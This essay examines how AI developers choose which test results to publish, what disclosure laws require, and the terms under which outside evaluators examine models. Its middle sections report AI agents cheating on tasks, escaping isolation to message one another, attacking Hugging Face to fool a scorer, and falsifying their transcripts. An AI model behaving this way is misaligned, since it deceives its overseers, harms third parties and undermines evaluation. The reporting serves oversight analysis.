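A developer can also choose how to run a test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two results that depend on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

| Harness | Score |
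|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness, the same for all developers | 62.7% |
| One using OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

ARC Prize considers the lower score the right one to compare with other models' scores. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score. Both scores are genuine, and a customer who will use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one. Readers could see the difference because the tester published both on the same day. If OpenAI had run the tests itself and published only the 99.9%, readers would have had to guess that another score existed.

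### Which version the developer tested

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, looked at whether companies tested their models before or after adding safeguards, or both. Testing without safeguards estimates the harm someone could do by stealing the model or getting around its refusals, while testing with them shows how well the refusals work. The table covers models from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't describe current system cards.

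| Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek's R1 | No | No |

A small test shows why one column isn't enough. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a weapon might make.

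| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column of results alone would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous. The second alone would put o1 in the same class as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be much more useful to anyone who got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they substituted questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They describe the exercise as an illustration rather than a formal safety evaluation.

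A developer may also publish results for an older model. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on it all along. The further evaluations may have been thorough, but readers had to trust Google on that.

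### Whether readers punish silence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that most companies feel little pressure from skeptical readers. The average score out of 100 was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the drop in 2025 may be because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But only 30% of the companies contacted for the 2025 index agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

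Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

Business customers do seem to make developers disclose more. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power. A corporate customer can ask questions before signing a contract and may face legal trouble if the answers are wrong. But with only four such companies, the difference could have other causes.

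In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its flagship model, but in 2025 it didn't. Silence is easier to interpret when a firm has reported the same kind of figure before, because the firm probably knows it.

Even a perfectly skeptical customer may not put much pressure on a developer to disclose a model's dangerous abilities. If he assumes that the model could help terrorists, he may still pay the same price for it, because the harm would probably fall on other people. Investors have a similar reason to overlook such risks unless they expect lawsuits or regulation. This breaks one of the conditions for unravelling, that the receiver acts more in the sender's favor when he thinks better of her. Gallagher notes that OpenAI's valuation had reached $730 billion in early 2026. Investors may have thought the gaps in its disclosures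 were irrelevant to profits, so the valuation doesn't show that they had misread those disclosures.

A developer may not bother to hide bad news if disclosing it would do the developer little harm. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

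### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have some good reasons to keep evidence private. A full account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could help someone make one, and details of a successful attack on the safeguards could help others repeat it. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify some secrecy, but propose that companies tell the public at least whether a model crossed a stated danger threshold, and give governments the full methods and results. A skeptical public would then treat every model below the threshold as if it were just below, but would still learn more than it does from a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

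Secret test questions can also make a benchmark more reliable, because developers can't train their models on the answers. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks private brought scores closer to user satisfaction in most cases but moved them further away in a few. The simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions, and Dave and colleagues offer it only as a source of hypotheses.

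Protecting trade secrets is a stronger excuse for withholding some facts than others. A list of training data could reveal a lot to both rivals and copyright holders' lawyers. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, attribute the growing secrecy about data to both competition and fear of liability. Avoiding liability saves the company money, but that isn't a reason for a regulator to accept nondisclosure.

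A rival or an attacker would seem to gain less from knowing how many versions a company tested before picking one, or whether a result came from a model with safeguards, so secrecy about these facts deserves more suspicion.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require some disclosure from the developers of the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
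|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new general-purpose models |
| Main public disclosures | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models that pose systemic risk |
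| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, which lets a skeptical reader see that something is missing.

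The incident rule covers mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, so it might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The reports go to the state's emergency services office rather than to the public.

Gallagher doubts that a $1 million penalty will deter companies of this size. By the earlier condition for making a lie unprofitable, the penalty would deter only violations that gained a company less than $1 million, even if detection were certain, unless the company also feared for its reputation. Under the EU's much larger penalty, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which would deter violations worth up to $30 million if the chance of detection were 5%.

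A large penalty does little until someone enforces it. Blankvoort and colleagues found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summary of training data that the EU requires. Of the five summaries they could assess, four met their standard, including some from small open-source teams. So preparing one is manageable, although a small team may have fewer secrets and lawsuits to worry about. The large companies also had time under the law. The European Commission could not fine them before August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

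California and New York require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks but let the companies decide most of the contents, which gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. That document was much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Gallagher also cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards.

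### Whether a duty to publish could discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a seller may stop testing if the law makes her publish whatever she finds. Such a law seems unlikely to stop most testing by AI developers, because they need the results to improve and sell their models. The risk is greater for tests where the main effect of a bad result would be to delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

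Voluntary rules have already created this kind of pressure. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy, which required the company to add safeguards or pause if its models had certain dangerous abilities. As Gallagher recounts, Karnofsky later wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked those abilities, though he didn't believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

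The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a missing test can help a developer. OpenAI argued that its framework required the disputed safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler rejected that reading. If OpenAI's reading is right, a developer without a good test for the ability may never have to add the safeguards. Such tests may be hard to build, so the lack of one doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding an answer.

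California's SB 53 has not been in force long enough to show whether developers test less because of it. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as publication. The EU does this for models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must evaluate them under standardized protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and then to do what they said, so each company still largely decides which tests it has to run.

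## Outside evaluators of AI models

An outside evaluator can run tests that a developer would rather skip and publish results that the developer would rather omit. Whether it does depends largely on the terms on which the developer gives it access, which evaluators now often publish with their findings.

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and doesn't charge developers for its independent assessments. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees either. But both generally need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with these government bodies as voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can therefore decline to invite it back.

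### Three readings of one model

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

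| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, and counting it as success can overstate it. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

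A developer free to publish only one of METR's three figures would have chosen the highest to impress customers or the lowest to reassure a regulator worried about dangerous abilities. Readers who saw only that figure would have had to guess which audience the developer had in mind before they could assume the worst. With all three figures, readers could see that the test couldn't settle the question.

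METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so anyone who relies on its conclusion also relies partly on OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the model didn't reach even the lower "High" level, a claim that METR's report neither confirmed nor contradicted.

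METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about incidents inside the company. METR said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported misbehaviour is therefore hard to classify as good or bad news, like the replaced gearbox in the earlier example.

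### The right to block a report

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that this review would cover only confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

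Readers may never learn that a blocked report existed. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault. An evaluator examines 50 of the models, chosen at random, and correctly identifies the ten faulty ones among them. Developers block all ten unfavourable reports, so readers see 40 favourable reports and 60 models with no report. If readers don't know which models the evaluator examined, they put the chance of a fault in each of the 60 at one in three. If the evaluator announces every examination before it starts, readers know which ten reports are missing and can infer that all ten models are faulty.

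Announcing an evaluation in advance works like registering a clinical trial. A developer might block a report to protect a trade secret rather than to hide a fault, so a missing report would be strong evidence of a fault but not proof.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

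OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

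The investigators also found that some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, which look like verifiable evidence because the computer records each command an agent runs. These agents made the transcript show one command while they ran another. Around 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

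OpenAI chose which evidence to hand over, so the investigators had to judge whether it was complete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added a much larger set, covering agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check gave them evidence that OpenAI had left little out, which a sender usually can't prove.

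The investigation couldn't reveal anything about events outside the period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators didn't examine either. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack. METR has argued that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

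The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have caught a lie. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

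The evaluators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the start to let them describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. For example, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

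In a footnote, the investigators also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can have a reason to please the developer even if it takes no money.

### Evaluators inside the companies

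In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

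Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* summarizes METR's terms at Anthropic. The table compares both sets of terms with those of the Hugging Face investigation.

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
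|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Three people for six days | Six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | METR normally takes none | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team, except for user data, legal material and model design | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
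| Limits on publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic can have information in set categories removed | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which matters because the Hugging Face attack mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It will, though, give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

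According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would also be narrower than METR had proposed. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

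Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team can speak to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators need such conversations to discover what they have missed, and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

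Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may volunteer less, and an evaluator would have no way to know what they left out.

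Apollo's terms partly deal with this problem by letting it say where evidence is missing (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

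A skeptical reader then at least knows that OpenAI withheld something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Both companies chose their own evaluators. Individual Transluce staff members also need approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Unlike the auditors under Gujarat's new system, none of these evaluators was assigned at random.

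Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but if it upsets Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation fee.

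Goodfire's position at OpenAI is different because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

Evaluators that refuse payment from developers avoid one conflict of interest but are short of money for a growing amount of work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs a viable business model. If all developers contributed to a central fund like the one in Gujarat, the fund could pay evaluators without letting any developer choose its own evaluator.

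Evaluators also differ in how freely they can publish. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which does narrower reviews, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. "Independently evaluated" on a system card could therefore refer to very different arrangements. Transluce plans to report its conditions in a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Dave and colleagues, the forum's minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

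### Checks the developer can't predict

An evaluator with good access can still miss a problem if the developer knows when and where the evaluator will look. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 periods and an auditor who compares some of those figures with the truth. The auditor flags a gap only if it is too large to be sampling error.

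Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 90% of attacks when they block 85%. If the claim covers 1,000 attacks, the auditor's rule flags any gap above 1.9 percentage points and catches the exaggeration. If it covers only 100, the rule allows a gap of up to 5.9 points, so the five-point exaggeration goes undetected. The auditor can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of tests.

The developer can also report honestly when it expects an audit and exaggerate the rest of the time. A random schedule doesn't prevent this if the developer sees it in advance. If the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 periods, a developer that exaggerates in three periods has about a 75% chance of being audited in at least one of those three. The simulation shows how these tactics work, but it can't show how often real firms would use them, because Burnat and Davidson don't model the firm's incentives.

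UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the claims, models and periods that Apollo will examine. OpenAI could therefore be less careful about everything else. This is less of a problem with records of earlier training runs, because OpenAI can't go back and make a model behave better in them. That makes METR and Transluce's access to such records particularly useful.

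The evaluators themselves are also hard to check. OpenAI has given its four assessors largely different subjects, so they are unlikely to repeat one another's work the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. But the more an evaluator relies on confidential evidence, the less of its work outsiders can repeat. A developer could let a second evaluator re-run a random part of the first one's analysis under the same confidentiality terms.

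### The accord and the states

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted soon afterwards that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently meet its commitments using evaluators it has chosen, on terms it has negotiated.

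Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, would make outside scrutiny compulsory, so a developer could not avoid it by declining to invite an evaluator. But Gujarat's old audits were compulsory too, and Illinois's could be just as unreliable if developers hire their own auditors and nobody re-checks the auditors' work. Developers could also easily prepare for an annual audit on a known date unless the auditor examined records from the whole year.

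California's auditor registry can help readers find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't make the auditor independent of the client. It would be more useful if it also listed every engagement, including those that ended without a report. Readers could then see when a developer had switched auditors, much as a public list of rating requests would expose an issuer that shopped for a good rating.

A lawsuit can go further than any of these arrangements because a court can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove this, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

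### Rival developers as witnesses

Rival developers have the skill to test one another's models and a commercial reason to publish any faults they find. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But a rival can normally test only what a customer can use, so it can't see internal incidents or count the versions the developer tried. In Milgrom and Roberts's courtroom example, the builder and the client could each prove all ten facts, whereas an AI developer holds most of the evidence against itself.

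Rivalry between developers has improved the terms of outside evaluation. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, and critics then judged OpenAI by it when the company granted narrower access. METR's terms at Anthropic also show that a developer can give outsiders wide access without keeping a veto over what they publish, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that closer scrutiny is impractical.

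Competitors are less likely to expose problems they share. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into other organizations' systems. If either company drew attention to the other's failures, it would invite questions about its own and strengthen the case for rules that would bind them both. ITPro has reported that one testing firm, Irregular, was the source of the misconfigured tests behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so none of the three can easily criticize the others for relying on it.

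Shared problems sometimes come to light, however. ITPro describes a wave of admissions by AI companies after the news about Hugging Face. Once the public knew that such incidents happened, a company that said nothing looked more suspicious. The companies may also have searched their records and found incidents they had missed, or expected a victim to go public first.
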